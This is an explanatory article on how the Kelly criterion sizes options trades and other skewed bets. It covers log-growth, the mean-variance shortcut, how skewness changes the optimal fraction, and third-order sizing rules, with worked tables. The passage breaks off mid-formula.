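# The Kelly criterion for options and other skewed bets: how non-normal payoffs change the optimal fraction

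## What does the Kelly rule maximise, and what kind of bet is an option?

The Kelly criterion is a rule for choosing what share of one's wealth to stake on a favourable bet that is repeated many times. It selects the share that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which also makes wealth grow fastest over a long run of bets. J. L. Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published the rule in 1956 in a paper on communication theory. The mathematician Edward Thorp applied it to blackjack in the early 1960s and later to the securities markets. In *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, Thorp (2006) estimates that the rule helped him make 80 billion dollars' worth of bets in those markets over thirty years. Economists call it the growth-optimal strategy, or maximising logarithmic utility.

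An option is a contract whose value depends on the price of another asset, often a company's shares. The best-known shortcut for the Kelly rule divides a bet's expected return by its variance. It works when returns are small and roughly symmetric, so it suits options poorly. An option buyer may well lose the whole stake and occasionally makes several times that amount, while the seller usually collects a modest sum but occasionally takes a very large loss.

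### Why the logarithm

Suppose a bettor stakes the same fraction f of current wealth on every bet. Write X for the net return, meaning the profit or loss per unit of stake, so that X = −1 when the bettor loses the whole stake. (The formulas here ignore interest on idle cash.) One bet multiplies wealth by 1 + fX, and n bets multiply it by

(1 + fX₁)(1 + fX₂) … (1 + fXₙ).

Because gains and losses multiply, they do not cancel the way sums do: a gain of 50 per cent followed by a loss of 50 per cent leaves 75 per cent of the starting money. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. The average of many independent draws of log(1 + fX) settles down to its expected value. That expected value is the growth rate,

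G(f) = E[log(1 + fX)],

where log is the natural logarithm. Lototsky and Pollok (2020), in *Kelly Criterion*, prove that wealth after n bets behaves like exp(nG(f)), with a relative error in the exponent that shrinks to zero as n grows. The Kelly fraction, f*, is the f that makes G(f) largest.

Maximising expected wealth instead is a bad target because it can lead to almost certain ruin. Ferguson, in *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, imagines a gamble offered once a day for twenty days, which doubles the stake with probability 2/3 and loses it with probability 1/3. To maximise expected wealth, the bettor should stake everything every day. The expected result is then 315 times the starting money, but the probability of ending with nothing is 0.9997. The entire average comes from the roughly 1 in 3,300 chance of winning all twenty bets, which would multiply the starting money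 by more than a million. The table shows results for some other fractions in the same gamble.

| Fraction staked | Expected wealth after 20 bets (start = 1) | Growth rate per bet, G(f) | exp(20 × G(f)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.9 | 0.028 | 1.8 |
| 0.33 | 8.2 | 0.057 | 3.1 |
| 0.50 | 21.8 | 0.039 | 2.2 |
| 0.80 | 113 | −0.145 | 0.06 |
| 1.00 | 315 | minus infinity | 0 |

Expected wealth keeps rising down the table. The last column, a much better guide to what a bettor will typically have, peaks at a stake of one third and then falls sharply.

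Kelly (1956) approached this through telecommunications in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. He imagined a gambler whose private wire carries the results of baseball games while bets are still open at the original odds. If the messages are always correct, the gambler bets everything and doubles the money with each game. If each message has some chance of being wrong, betting everything still maximises expected wealth, but the gambler ends up "broke with probability one if he continued indefinitely". Kelly therefore maximised the growth rate and found that its highest value equals the rate at which the wire transmits information, as Claude Shannon had defined it a few years earlier. If two-thirds of the messages are correct, that rate is 0.0817 bits per message. Converted from base-two to natural logarithms, it is 0.0566, the peak growth rate of Ferguson's gamble.

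Kelly wrote that he used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, not because of the value the gambler sets on money. He also gave a case where it would be the wrong thing to maximise. If a gambler's wife allows him one dollar a week to bet and forbids him to reinvest the winnings, his gains add instead of multiplying, and he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. The theory therefore applies only to a bettor who can reinvest profits and vary the size of the bet. This includes an options trader who sizes each position from the current account balance, but not one who risks the same sum every month regardless of past results.

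Kelly compared his gambler only with others who also bet in a fixed way, and he said that wider theorems remained to be proved. Breiman proved them in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961). In the long run, a bettor who maximises expected log wealth does at least as well as a rival using any other strategy, including one that changes with the history of play. If the rival's strategy does not come close to the same bets, the ratio of the bettor's wealth to the rival's grows without limit. The bettor also needs the least expected time to reach a target sum as that sum grows large. These results concern very long runs. Kelly granted that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the best strategy depends on how the gambler weighs a fortune against being broke, and many who use the rule stake only part of the Kelly fraction.

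### Finding the best fraction

Differentiating the growth rate twice gives

G′(f) = E[X/(1 + fX)] and G″(f) = −E[X²/(1 + fX)²].

The second derivative is minus an average of squares, so it is negative for any bet that is not always a draw. The graph of G(f) is therefore concave, a single hump, and it can have only one peak. Whitmeyer (2026), in *To Gamble, Perchance to Grow*, states the same property for an investor who divides money between one safe and one risky asset: the best risky share exists and is unique. At the peak the slope is zero, which gives the general first-order condition

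E[X/(1 + f*X)] = 0.

The denominator is the wealth left after each outcome, as a multiple of the wealth before it. Dividing by it gives more weight to outcomes that leave the bettor poorer. Without this weighting, the condition would be on the plain average return. At f = 0 every weight is one, so the slope is E[X], the expected net return per unit of stake, or edge. The optimal stake is therefore above zero for any bet with a positive edge, though it may be small.

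The stake also has an upper limit. If the worst outcome loses a per unit staked, a bettor who stakes the fraction 1/a, called the ruin bound, loses everything when that outcome occurs. As f approaches this bound, the worst outcome's weight grows without limit, so if that outcome has positive probability, the slope turns negative before f reaches the bound. The Kelly fraction then lies strictly between zero and the ruin bound.

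With only two outcomes the algebra is short. Let the bet gain b per unit of stake with probability p and lose a with probability q = 1 − p. The first-order condition reads

pb/(1 + fb) = qa/(1 − fa).

Multiplying out gives pb − qa = fab(p + q). Since p + q = 1,

f* = (pb − qa)/(ab) = p/a − q/b.

The numerator pb − qa is the edge, so the Kelly fraction of a two-outcome bet is the edge divided by the product of the gain and the loss. In Ferguson's gamble, a and b are both 1 and the edge is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so f* = 1/3, as in the table.

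Thorp takes a more realistic coin with a smaller edge, which wins 53 per cent of the time at even money. The Kelly fraction is 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06. At that stake the growth rate is 0.0018 per toss, and wealth takes about 385 tosses to double. Betting less only slows growth, but the growth rate falls to zero at a stake of just under 12 per cent, roughly twice the Kelly fraction. Above that, wealth tends to zero in the long run even though every toss favours the bettor, so not betting at all would be better.

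The loss a is needed because an investor in financial markets who buys on credit, or sells short (sells borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply), can lose far more than the sum first put down. Thorp gave this answer to an objection he recalls from a 1997 online discussion, that a is a needless complication because a bettor, as in a casino, can lose only the stake. For readers who insisted on a bet with exactly two outcomes, he suggested selling an all-or-nothing option.

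The Kelly fraction is also higher when a losing bet takes only part of the stake. Whitmeyer gives the example of an asset that either halves or quadruples, with equal chances. Here a = 0.5 and b = 3, and the formula gives 1 − 1/6 = 5/6 of wealth. Lototsky and Pollok consider a bet that gains 50 per cent or loses 10 per cent, with equal chances. The Kelly fraction is 4, so the bettor would borrow three times their own wealth and stake all of it together with their own money. This is still below the ruin bound of 1/0.1 = 10 times wealth, and one loss would take 40 per cent of the bettor's money.

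Tepelyan and Lam (2026) note in *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* that the Kelly problem has no analytical solution in general, although the two-outcome bet is an exception. With three or more outcomes, the optimal fraction usually has to be found numerically, which is easy for a single bet. The slope G′(f) falls steadily as f rises, so one can try a fraction, calculate the slope by adding up the probability-weighted terms X/(1 + fX), and raise the fraction if the sum is positive or lower it if the sum is negative. Halving the search interval each time quickly gives a close approximation.

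### The mean-variance formula

The shortcut comes from replacing the logarithm with the start of its power series,

log(1 + fX) = fX − f²X²/2 + f³X³/3 − …

If fX is small, the terms from the cube onwards hardly matter. Write μ for the edge and σ² for the variance of X. Keeping the first two terms gives

G(f) ≈ fμ − f²(σ² + μ²)/2,

because the average of X² is the variance plus the square of the mean. When the edge is small its square is negligible beside the variance. Dropping it leaves a parabola whose peak lies at

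f = μ/σ².

This is the mean-variance formula. Much of its appeal is that it needs only two numbers, while the exact condition needs every possible outcome and its probability.

The accuracy of the shortcut μ/σ² depends on the bet. For Thorp's 53 per cent coin, the edge is 0.06 and the variance 0.9964, so the shortcut gives 0.0602 against a true 0.06. For Ferguson's gamble it gives 0.375 against 0.333. For Whitmeyer's asset it gives about 0.41, half the correct 0.83, because the shortcut assumes small returns and this asset can return plus 300 per cent. Tepelyan and Lam show how the shortcut diverges from the exact fraction for bets that lose the whole stake or gain a fixed amount. The exact fraction for these bets is μ/(μ + σ²/(1 + μ)). With the variance held constant, this approaches μ/σ² as the edge approaches zero and approaches 1 as the edge grows, whereas the shortcut grows without limit.

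There is one setting in which the formula is exact. Thorp starts from an asset that moves up or down with equal chances over some period and chops the period into n short steps. Each step returns μ/n plus or minus σ/√n, so that the total drift and total variance stay the same. The bettor resets the stake to the fraction f of current wealth after every step. The squares of the n small returns add up to roughly σ² however fine the chopping. The cubes do not survive: each is of the order of 1/n^1.5, and n of them together come to something of the order of 1/√n, which vanishes as n grows. In the limit the growth rate per period is exactly

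G(f) = fμ − f²σ²/2,

and the Kelly fraction is exactly μ/σ².

For these coin-like steps, Lototsky and Pollok give the Kelly fraction at any finite n as μ/(σ² − μ²/n). Thorp's rough figures for the S&P 500 share index over Treasury bills are an edge of 5 per cent a year and a standard deviation of 15 per cent. With these figures, the fraction is 2.5 for one step a year and 2.24 for monthly steps, which is already close to the limit of 2.22.

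The argument assumes, as Thorp notes, that prices move without jumps, that the bettor can revise the position continuously, and that there are no trading costs or taxes. The first assumption matters most for skewed bets. A 30 per cent jump stays the same size however short the time step, so its cube never becomes negligible. The general growth rate that Lototsky and Pollok derive therefore keeps the full term log(1 + fx) for a jump of size x, and only the smooth part of the price movement reduces to a mean and a variance. An option bought and held to expiry behaves like a single large jump.

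### What an option buyer and an option seller stand to gain and lose

A call option gives its owner the right to buy an asset at a set price (the strike price) up to a set date (the expiry). A put option gives the right to sell at the strike price. The buyer pays the seller a premium at the start and never gets it back. The seller, or writer, must trade at the strike price if the buyer exercises the right.

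*An Introduction to Options*, an investor bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the example of a call with a strike price of $70 and a premium of $2.20 on a share trading at $68. Contracts normally cover 100 shares, so one call costs $220. If the share price is $65 at expiry, the option is worthless because nobody would use a right to buy at $70, and the buyer loses the $220. The buyer breaks even at $72.20, the strike price plus the premium, and makes a dollar of profit per share for every dollar the share price rises above that.

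To treat the call as a Kelly bet, take the premium as the stake. With S for the share price at expiry, K for the strike price and c for the premium, the buyer's net return is

X = max(S − K, 0)/c − 1,

and the seller's is the same number with its sign reversed. The next table applies this to the SEC's call and sets it beside the return on the share itself, bought at $68.

| Share price at expiry | Return on the share | Call buyer's net return | Call seller's net return |
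|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | −4% | −100% | +100% |
| $70 | +3% | −100% | +100% |
| $72.20 | +6% | 0% | 0% |
| $80 | +18% | +355% | −355% |
| $90 | +32% | +809% | −809% |

The buyer loses the whole premium if the share price is at or below $70, whether it is $69 or $20. Each dollar above $70 adds about 45 per cent of the premium to the buyer's return, so a fairly ordinary range of share prices produces a very wide range of returns. The distribution of those returns has a lump of probability at −100 per cent and a long thin tail to the right, which makes it far from normal.

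The seller's payoff is the reverse of the buyer's. According to FINRA's *Options*, a guide from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, the premium is the most a buyer can lose and the most a seller can make. Someone who sells a call without owning the shares can in theory lose an unlimited amount, since a share price has no upper limit. A put seller's loss is limited, because a share cannot fall below zero, but it can still be many times the premium. The SEC's matching put has the same $70 strike and $2.20 premium. If the company fails, the seller pays $70 for a worthless share and loses $67.80 after the premium, nearly 31 times the sum received.

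The same premium represents different risks for the buyer and seller of an option. A buyer who spends 2 per cent of wealth on premiums has 2 per cent at risk, but a seller who collects premiums worth 2 per cent of wealth may have many times that at risk. FINRA warns that the broker can demand substantial further deposits if the price moves against the seller.

Either side can close its position before the option expires. In the SEC's example, the share reaches $80 after two weeks and the call trades at $10.20, 20 cents more than exercising it would yield, because the share price still has time to rise. A trader who plans to sell early faces different possible outcomes from one who holds to expiry, so the X in the first-order condition is also different.

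### Measuring the lopsidedness

Skewness is the standard measure of how lopsided a distribution is. It is the probability-weighted average of the cubed deviations from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation and gives large ones more weight, so skewness is positive when rare large gains dominate and negative when rare large losses do.

Skewness is easy to calculate for an all-or-nothing option. Suppose a contract costs 1 and pays 10 with probability 0.1, and otherwise pays nothing. The buyer's net return is +9 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. The mean is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so the price is fair. The variance is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9, so the standard deviation is 3. The average cube of the return is 0.1 × 729 − 0.9 × 1 = 72, so the skewness is 72/27, or about 2.7. The seller gains 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 9 with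 probability 0.1, which gives the same mean and variance but a skewness of about −2.7.

A two-outcome bet has zero skewness if and only if both outcomes are equally likely, whatever the sizes of the payoffs. Whitmeyer's asset, which halves or quadruples with equal probability, therefore has zero skewness. Ferguson's gamble wins or loses the same amount, but its skewness is about −0.7 because losing is less likely than winning and lies further from the mean.

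The variance is 9 on both sides of the all-or-nothing contract because squaring a deviation removes its sign, whereas cubing keeps it. The mean-variance formula therefore assigns the same fraction to any two bets with the same edge and variance, whichever way they are skewed. For sold options, that fraction is usually too large.

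## Does skewness raise or lower the optimal fraction?

Writers on option trading seem to give opposite answers. Euan Sinclair (2018), in *Volatility Trading and Risk Management*, warns option sellers that they bet far too much if they ignore negative skewness. Elsewhere he recommends larger positions when skewness is positive, and he has proposed a formula that corrects the mean-variance fraction for skewness. *Kelly Math Weirdness*, a post on the options-trading blog Moontower, describes how the Kelly rule is biased towards negatively skewed bets.

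The claims are compatible because they apply to different comparisons. If two bets have the same mean and variance, the positively skewed one usually gets the larger fraction. The negatively skewed bet gets the larger fraction when the two have the same edge and can each lose the whole stake, because its much lower variance raises the fraction by more than its skewness lowers it.

### The two examples

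Sinclair was writing after a week in which funds that trade volatility, most of which sell options, had returned between plus 25 and minus 95 per cent, with a median loss of about 30 per cent. To explain how a professional fund could lose 95 per cent, he starts with an even-money bet that wins 55 per cent of the time, for which the Kelly fraction is 10 per cent. He then adds a rare large loss, so that the bet wins one dollar with probability 54.75 per cent, loses one dollar with probability 45 per cent and loses ten dollars with probability 0.25 per cent. This lowers the Kelly fraction to 4.89 per cent. (Sinclair writes 0.025 per cent, but only 0.25 makes the probabilities add up to one and reproduces his results.)

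The expected returns of the two bets differ noticeably, although Sinclair calls them practically indistinguishable. The rare loss cuts the edge by more than a quarter, from 10 cents to 7.25 cents, and raises the variance from 0.99 to 1.24. The mean-variance formula, which ignores skewness, gives 5.8 per cent for the second bet. About four-fifths of the fall in the optimal fraction therefore comes from the lower edge and higher variance. The remaining percentage point or so comes from the skewness and other details of the distribution.

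Moontower compares two bets that each have a 10 per cent edge and lose the whole stake when they lose. The first pays 10 to 1 and wins 10 per cent of the time. The second pays 22.22 per cent of the stake and wins 90 per cent of the time. The Kelly fraction is 1 per cent for the first and 45 per cent for the second.

| Bet | Edge | Variance | Skewness | Mean-variance fraction | Kelly fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
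| 10% chance of +10, otherwise −1 | 0.10 | 10.89 | +2.67 | 0.92% | 1% |
| 90% chance of +0.2222, otherwise −1 | 0.10 | 0.134 | −2.67 | 74% | 45% |

Volatility affects the optimal fraction more than skewness does in the table, as Moontower tentatively suggests. The variances differ by a factor of 81, and so do the mean-variance fractions. The exact fractions differ by a factor of 45, because taking account of the whole distribution raises the stake on the positively skewed bet and lowers the stake on the negatively skewed one. Moontower also concludes that "Kelly has a preference for high win rates", which bring negative skewness with them, but the negatively skewed bet gets the larger stake here because its variance is lower.

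The second bet has a growth rate of 0.026 at a stake of 45 per cent, but only 0.0015 at the 74 per cent given by the mean-variance formula. A bettor who used the formula would lose about 94 per cent of the available growth while risking nearly three-quarters of their wealth on every bet.

Variance and skewness move together in this example because a losing bet always takes the whole stake. If such a bet wins with probability p and has edge μ, its variance is (1 + μ)²(1 − p)/p. With μ fixed, raising p lowers both the variance and the skewness. Moontower's *Lessons from a skewed coin* shows the same effect with imaginary, fairly priced shares that can fall to zero. A $1 share that gains or loses a dollar with equal chances has a standard deviation of 100 per cent of its price. For a $2 share that gains one dollar with probability two-thirds and otherwise loses two, the figure is 71 per cent.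 The post calls this lower figure deceptive because the risk has moved into a rarer event.

### Separating skewness from variance

For two-outcome bets, a little algebra splits the Kelly fraction into its parts. As before, let the bet gain b with probability p and lose a with probability q = 1 − p, so that f* = μ/(ab). Write D = a + b for the distance between the outcomes and σ for the standard deviation. Then

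σ² = pqD² and skewness = (q − p)/√(pq).

The gain lies qD above the mean and the loss lies pD below it, which gives b = qD + μ and a = pD − μ. Their product is

ab = pqD² − μD(q − p) − μ².

The first term is the variance. Since D = σ/√(pq), the second is μσ times the skewness. Dividing μ by the product and writing S = μ/σ for the Sharpe ratio, the edge per unit of standard deviation, gives

f* = (μ/σ²) / (1 − S² − S × skewness).

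The numerator is the mean-variance formula and the denominator is the correction. The result is exact for any two-outcome bet, because such a bet has only three free quantities (two payoffs and one probability) and three moments are enough to recover them. Ebert's *On skewed risks in economic models and experiments* gives the explicit formulas. If a losing bet always takes the whole stake, only two free quantities remain, so Tepelyan and Lam could write the fraction for that case using only the mean and variance.

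Higher skewness makes the denominator smaller and the fraction larger. The effect grows with the Sharpe ratio, so even strong skewness changes the fraction little when a bet's edge is small relative to its risk. Moontower's two bets have equal and opposite skewness. The correction adds about 9 per cent to the stake on the positively skewed bet, which has a Sharpe ratio of 0.03, and takes about 40 per cent off the stake on the negatively skewed bet, which has a Sharpe ratio of 0.27.

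The S² term raises the fraction whatever the skewness. Whitmeyer's halving-or-quadrupling asset has zero skewness and a Sharpe ratio of 0.71, so its S² of 0.51 alone explains why the mean-variance formula gives only about half the correct fraction. The two terms cancel when the skewness equals −S, so the optimal fraction for a two-outcome bet with very mild negative skewness is still slightly higher than the formula gives.

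In the next table, the edge is always 0.1 and the standard deviation is always 1. Only the skewness varies, so the mean-variance formula gives 10 per cent for every row.

| Chance of winning | Gain | Loss | Skewness | Kelly fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.20 | 9.85 | −9.8 | 5.1% |
| 90% | 0.43 | 2.90 | −2.7 | 8.0% |
| 50% | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 10.1% |
| 10% | 3.10 | 0.23 | +2.7 | 13.8% |

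When the variance is fixed, the optimal stake gets smaller, not larger, as the bet wins more often, because the occasional loss has to be larger.

### Bets with more than two outcomes

The same comparison works for more complicated bets. Bet A returns −1, +1 or +7 with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its mean is 0.2, its variance 5.76 and its skewness +2.19. Bet B mirrors A about the mean, returning +1.4, −0.6 or −6.6 with the same probabilities. It has the same mean and variance, but its skewness is −2.19. The mean-variance formula gives an optimal fraction of 3.47 per cent for both bets.

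For bet A the first-order condition is

−0.7/(1 − f) + 0.2/(1 + f) + 0.7/(1 + 7f) = 0.

Clearing the fractions leaves 7f² + 4.4f − 0.2 = 0, whose positive root is 0.0426. For bet B the condition is

0.98/(1 + 1.4f) − 0.12/(1 − 0.6f) − 0.66/(1 − 6.6f) = 0,

which reduces to 5.544f² − 6.96f + 0.2 = 0. The root below the ruin bound is 0.0294. The Kelly fraction is thus 4.26 per cent for A and 2.94 per cent for B, so a bettor should stake about 45 per cent more on A although the two bets have the same edge and the same variance.

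The reason is the weight 1/(1 + fX) that the first-order condition gives each return. Cutting off the logarithm's power series after the squared term replaces this weight with the straight line 1 − fX, which is too low by f²X²/(1 + fX) for both gains and losses. Underweighting a large gain makes the stake too small, while underweighting a large loss makes it too big. At a stake of 3.47 per cent, the correct weight on B's loss of 6.6 is 1.30, but the line gives 1.23. The correct weight on A's gain of 7 is 0.80, and the line gives 0.76.

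This pair illustrates a general result. Economists say that one bet has less downside risk than another with the same mean and variance if its average squared shortfall below a target is no larger for any target. Bet A has less downside risk than bet B in this sense. Nakamura's *The Effects of (m,n)th-Degree Stochastic Dominant Shifts* shows that such a reduction in downside risk raises an investor's holding of a risky asset if relative temperance, which depends on the third and fourth derivatives of the utility function, is at most 3. Logarithmic utility meets this condition because its relative temperance is exactly 3.

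The function inside the first-order condition, x/(1 + fx), has the third derivative 6f²/(1 + fx)⁴, which is always positive. Any function with a positive third derivative has a higher average for A, the bet with less downside risk. At B's Kelly fraction, the slope of the growth rate is zero for B, so it is positive for A, and A's Kelly fraction is larger.

This orderly behaviour follows from the logarithm and some other utility functions, but many investors do not show it. Hadar and Seo (1990), in *The Effects of Shifts in a Return Distribution on Optimal Portfolios*, point out that a risk-averse investor may not buy more of an asset when its return distribution improves. Kira and Ziemba (1980), in *The Demand for a Risky Asset*, report that under many common utility functions demand does not always rise with such improvements. For a Kelly bettor with a single bet, replacing any outcome with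 a better one can only raise the fraction, because x/(1 + fx) increases with x.

In *How skewness influences optimal allocation in a risky asset*, Eling, Sudheesh and Tibiletti (2013) study an investor with constant absolute risk aversion, who would put the same amount of money at risk however rich they became. They start from a normal return and add a lopsided random shock. Under certain conditions, a positive shock raises the optimal holding of the risky asset and a negative one lowers it. This agrees in direction with the Kelly case, but it is weaker evidence about skewness itself because the shock also changes the mean and variance.

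### Why skewness cannot replace an edge

Positive skewness enlarges the stake on a favourable bet, but it never makes an unfavourable bet worth taking on its own. Since the growth curve starts with a slope equal to the edge and is concave, a zero or negative edge means that growth declines from the first penny staked and never turns up again. A lottery ticket may have enormous positive skewness, but if it costs more than its expected prize, the Kelly fraction is zero. The buyer and the seller of a fairly priced all-or-nothing contract should both stake nothing, despite their opposite skewness. (An option with a negative edge can still earn a place beside other assets whose losses it offsets.)

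Ñíguez, Paya and Peel, in *Pure Higher-Order Effects in the Portfolio Choice Model*, reach the same conclusion for risk-averse investors in general. They expand the optimal holding in powers of the edge. The first term is the usual one in mean and variance, and skewness first appears in the next term, multiplied by the square of the edge. For logarithmic utility their first two terms come to

f ≈ (μ/σ²)(1 + S × skewness).

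The exact two-outcome formula gives the same expression when S is small. If the edge is zero, both terms vanish.

They also apply the expansion to real returns on the S&P 500 and Treasury bills from 1926 to 2003. Based on the mean and variance alone, an investor with logarithmic utility would hold 2.05 times their wealth in shares. Adding the skewness term lowers this to 1.91, and adding the next term, which includes the fourth moment, lowers it to 1.60. Skewness therefore lowers the fraction for the broad US share market by about 7 per cent, and the next term has a larger effect.

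### When higher skewness goes with a smaller stake

A bet can have positive skewness and still carry a dangerous loss, because the third moment describes only one aspect of a distribution. One such bet gains 5 per cent with probability 0.98, gains 120 per cent with probability 0.01 and loses the whole stake with probability 0.01. Its mean return is 5.1 per cent, its standard deviation 15.6 per cent and its skewness +0.94. A coin toss that gains 20.7 per cent or loses 10.5 per cent has the same mean and standard deviation but zero skewness.

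The Kelly fraction for the coin is 2.36, so the bettor would borrow to stake more than twice their wealth. The first bet, which is positively skewed, can lose the whole stake, so its Kelly fraction must be below 1 whatever its skewness, and is 0.81. Its rare gain contributes more to the third moment than its rare loss does, but at high stakes the loss affects the logarithm of wealth far more. Only this bet can lose more than 10.5 per cent, so its positive skewness does not mean it has less downside risk than the coin.

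Brockett and Kahane (1992), in *Risk, Return, Skewness and Preference*, show that an investor with any common risk-averse utility function may prefer a project with a lower mean, a higher variance and lower positive skewness, all at once. Brockett and Garven (1998), in *A Reexamination of the Relationship Between Preferences and Moment Orderings*, construct pairs of smooth, single-peaked distributions with equal means in which the investor prefers the one with the larger variance and the lower skewness. These results concern the choice between two projects, while the Kelly fraction concerns how much to put into one. The coin example shows that skewness can be an unreliable guide to sizing as well.

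Ebert (2010), in *Moment characterization of higher-order risk preferences*, proves that the third and higher odd central moments of a two-outcome bet all have the same sign, so they all indicate skew in the same direction. Chiu, in *Skewness Preference, Risk Taking and Expected Utility Maximisation*, shows that decisions between such bets depend on a trade-off between mean, variance and skewness. With three or more outcomes, the safe course is to solve the first-order condition using the full list of returns.

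### Changing the payoff itself

Contracts often alter a payoff by a fixed rule, for example by capping the gain or limiting the loss. Whitmeyer asks which of these rules always move the Kelly investor's optimal fraction in the same direction. An asset returns a total of r per unit invested, and a rule h changes every payoff r to h(r) for both the safe and the risky asset. The investor can put anywhere from none to all of their wealth into the risky asset.

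Under a concave rule, each extra unit of payoff adds less than the one before, so large gains shrink the most and the distribution never becomes more positively skewed. Whitmeyer proves that concavity is necessary, but not sufficient, to guarantee that a rule never makes the investor less cautious. A rule h lowers the risky share, or leaves it unchanged, for every safe return and every risky bet if and only if h is strictly increasing and concave and the ratio r/h(r) is convex. It raises the share, or leaves it unchanged, in every case if and only if h is strictly increasing and convex and r/h(r) is concave.

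The halving-or-quadrupling asset shows why the second condition is necessary. With a safe payoff of 1, the risky share is 5/6. Taking the square root of every payoff is a concave change that lowers the good outcome from 4 to 2 but raises the bad outcome from 0.5 to 0.71, and the risky share rises to 1. The table lists this counterexample with two rules that Whitmeyer gives as reliable in one direction, with the constant in the last rule set to 1.

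| Rule | Safe payoff | Risky payoffs | Risky return relative to safe | Risky share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 0.5 or 4 | −50% or +300% | 0.83 |
| Square root of r | 1 | 0.71 or 2 | −29% or +100% | 1 (limit) |
| r/(1 + r) | 0.5 | 0.33 or 0.8 | −33% or +60% | 0.67 |
| r + 1 | 2 | 1.5 or 5 | −25% or +150% | 1 (limit) |

The two conditions correspond to the two ends of the range of possible shares. Near a share of zero, a bettor's wealth barely changes, so only the plain returns matter. The square root shrinks the gain to 33 per cent of its former size and the loss to 59 per cent, which favours less risk. Near a share of one, the bettor's wealth after each outcome is almost equal to the risky payoff, and the first-order condition divides each return by that wealth. After this division, the gain is 67 per cent of its former size and the loss only 41 per cent, which favours more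 risk. The original share of 5/6 is close enough to one that the second effect outweighs the first. Whitmeyer proves that a rule that passes the test at both ends also passes it everywhere in between.

The two outcomes remain equally likely under every rule in the table, which keeps the skewness at zero. Demand shifts only because the mean and variance of the relative return change. So even a contract that trims the upside more than the downside does not necessarily reduce the optimal stake.

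A floor under the payoff has a clearer effect. Whitmeyer considers an investor who, after seeing what an asset has paid, can exchange that payoff for an outside amount B, and so receives whichever is larger. B may be random, provided that it is independent of the assets' returns and has some chance of falling below any given positive payoff. This option never lowers the risky share. If B is below the safe return, the option reduces some losses on the risky asset and leaves its gains unchanged. If B is above the safe return, the investor receives B from either the safe asset or a failed risky one, while a sufficiently good risky outcome still pays more.

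Suppose an asset gains 80 per cent or loses 50 per cent with equal probability. The Kelly fraction is 37.5 per cent. A floor that limits the loss to 40 per cent raises the edge from 0.15 to 0.20 and lowers the variance from 0.42 to 0.36, and the Kelly fraction rises to 62.5 per cent. This assumes the floor is free. A put option that gives the same protection has a premium, which reduces the return in every outcome and can cancel the increase in the fraction.

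## How accurate are formulas that add a term for skewness?

Adding a term for skewness usually makes the mean-variance formula more accurate when no single outcome can change wealth by much. With options, the simplest version has no solution when positive skewness is strong enough, and it can give a stake above the ruin bound when a rare loss is severe.

### The third-order rule

The mean-variance formula keeps the first two terms of the power series for the logarithm. Keeping the cube as well brings in skewness. Write m₁, m₂ and m₃ for the averages of X, X² and X³. These are raw moments, which measure returns from zero and not from their mean. The growth rate is then approximately

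G(f) ≈ fm₁ − f²m₂/2 + f³m₃/3.

Setting the slope to zero gives the quadratic equation m₁ − fm₂ + f²m₃ = 0, and the relevant solution is

f = [m₂ − √(m₂² − 4m₁m₃)]/(2m₃).

*Bet Sizing With Skewed Returns*, a post on an investment blog, explains the choice of root by letting m₃ shrink towards zero. The root with the minus sign then approaches m₁/m₂, the answer without a skewness term, while the other root goes to infinity. The second derivative is also negative at the root with the minus sign, so that root is a local maximum.

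The formula divides by zero when m₃ is exactly zero, but this is easy to repair. Multiplying top and bottom by m₂ + √(m₂² − 4m₁m₃) gives

f = 2m₁/[m₂ + √(m₂² − 4m₁m₃)].

This form also shows that, for a bet with a positive edge, a negative m₃ lowers the fraction below m₁/m₂, while a positive m₃ raises it to at most twice m₁/m₂.

The starting point m₁/m₂ is slightly smaller than the mean-variance fraction μ/σ², because m₂ equals σ² + μ². *Expected Utility Maximization and the Optimal Portfolio of Risky Assets* (Whelan, 2026) shows that m₁/m₂ is the mean-variance fraction divided by 1 + S², where S is the Sharpe ratio, and that the same holds for a portfolio of many assets. If the edge rises while the standard deviation stays fixed, m₁/m₂ starts to fall once S passes 1. The exact Kelly fraction cannot fall in this case, because improving every outcome can only raise it.

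The raw third moment also differs from skewness. The two are related by

m₃ = skewness × σ³ + 3μσ² + μ³,

so a favourable bet with no skewness at all still has a positive m₃. Anyone who puts the variance and the central third moment into the rule in place of m₂ and m₃ will get a different answer.

### A trade with no solution

Sinclair and Reuben Brooks proposed the third-order rule for sizing option positions. Sinclair's example is a real trade with an expected return of 25.3 per cent and a standard deviation of 201 per cent. Without a skewness term, the fraction is about 0.062.

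The rule has no real solution if 4m₁m₃ exceeds m₂², because the quantity under the square root is then negative. For this trade, that happens when the skewness exceeds about 1.67. The next table applies the rule to two-outcome bets with the same mean and standard deviation as the trade, because their exact Kelly fractions are easy to calculate.

| Skewness | Third-order rule | Fourth-order rule | Exact fraction |
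|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.9% | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| −1 | 5.8% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| 0 | 6.5% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| +1 | 7.8% | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| +2 | no solution | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| +3 | no solution | 8.1% | 10.3% |

A skewness above 1.67 is not unusual for a bought option. Any position with this mean and standard deviation that can lose no more than its stake has a skewness of at least 0.98. A bet that either loses the whole stake or gains 348 per cent has this minimum skewness. A call option has a higher skewness because its gains are spread over a long tail.

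The solution disappears because the shortened series overstates the logarithm for large gains. Let y = fX be the change in wealth as a share of wealth. The slope of the logarithm of 1 + y is 1/(1 + y), which keeps falling as y grows, but the slope of the series up to the cube is 1 − y + y², which falls until y reaches one half and then rises. Beyond a gain of 50 per cent of wealth, each further dollar therefore adds more to the approximation than the last. If such gains contribute enough to the average, the approximate growth rate keeps rising with the stake and has no peak.

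The fourth moment repairs this. With m₄ for the average of X⁴, the condition becomes

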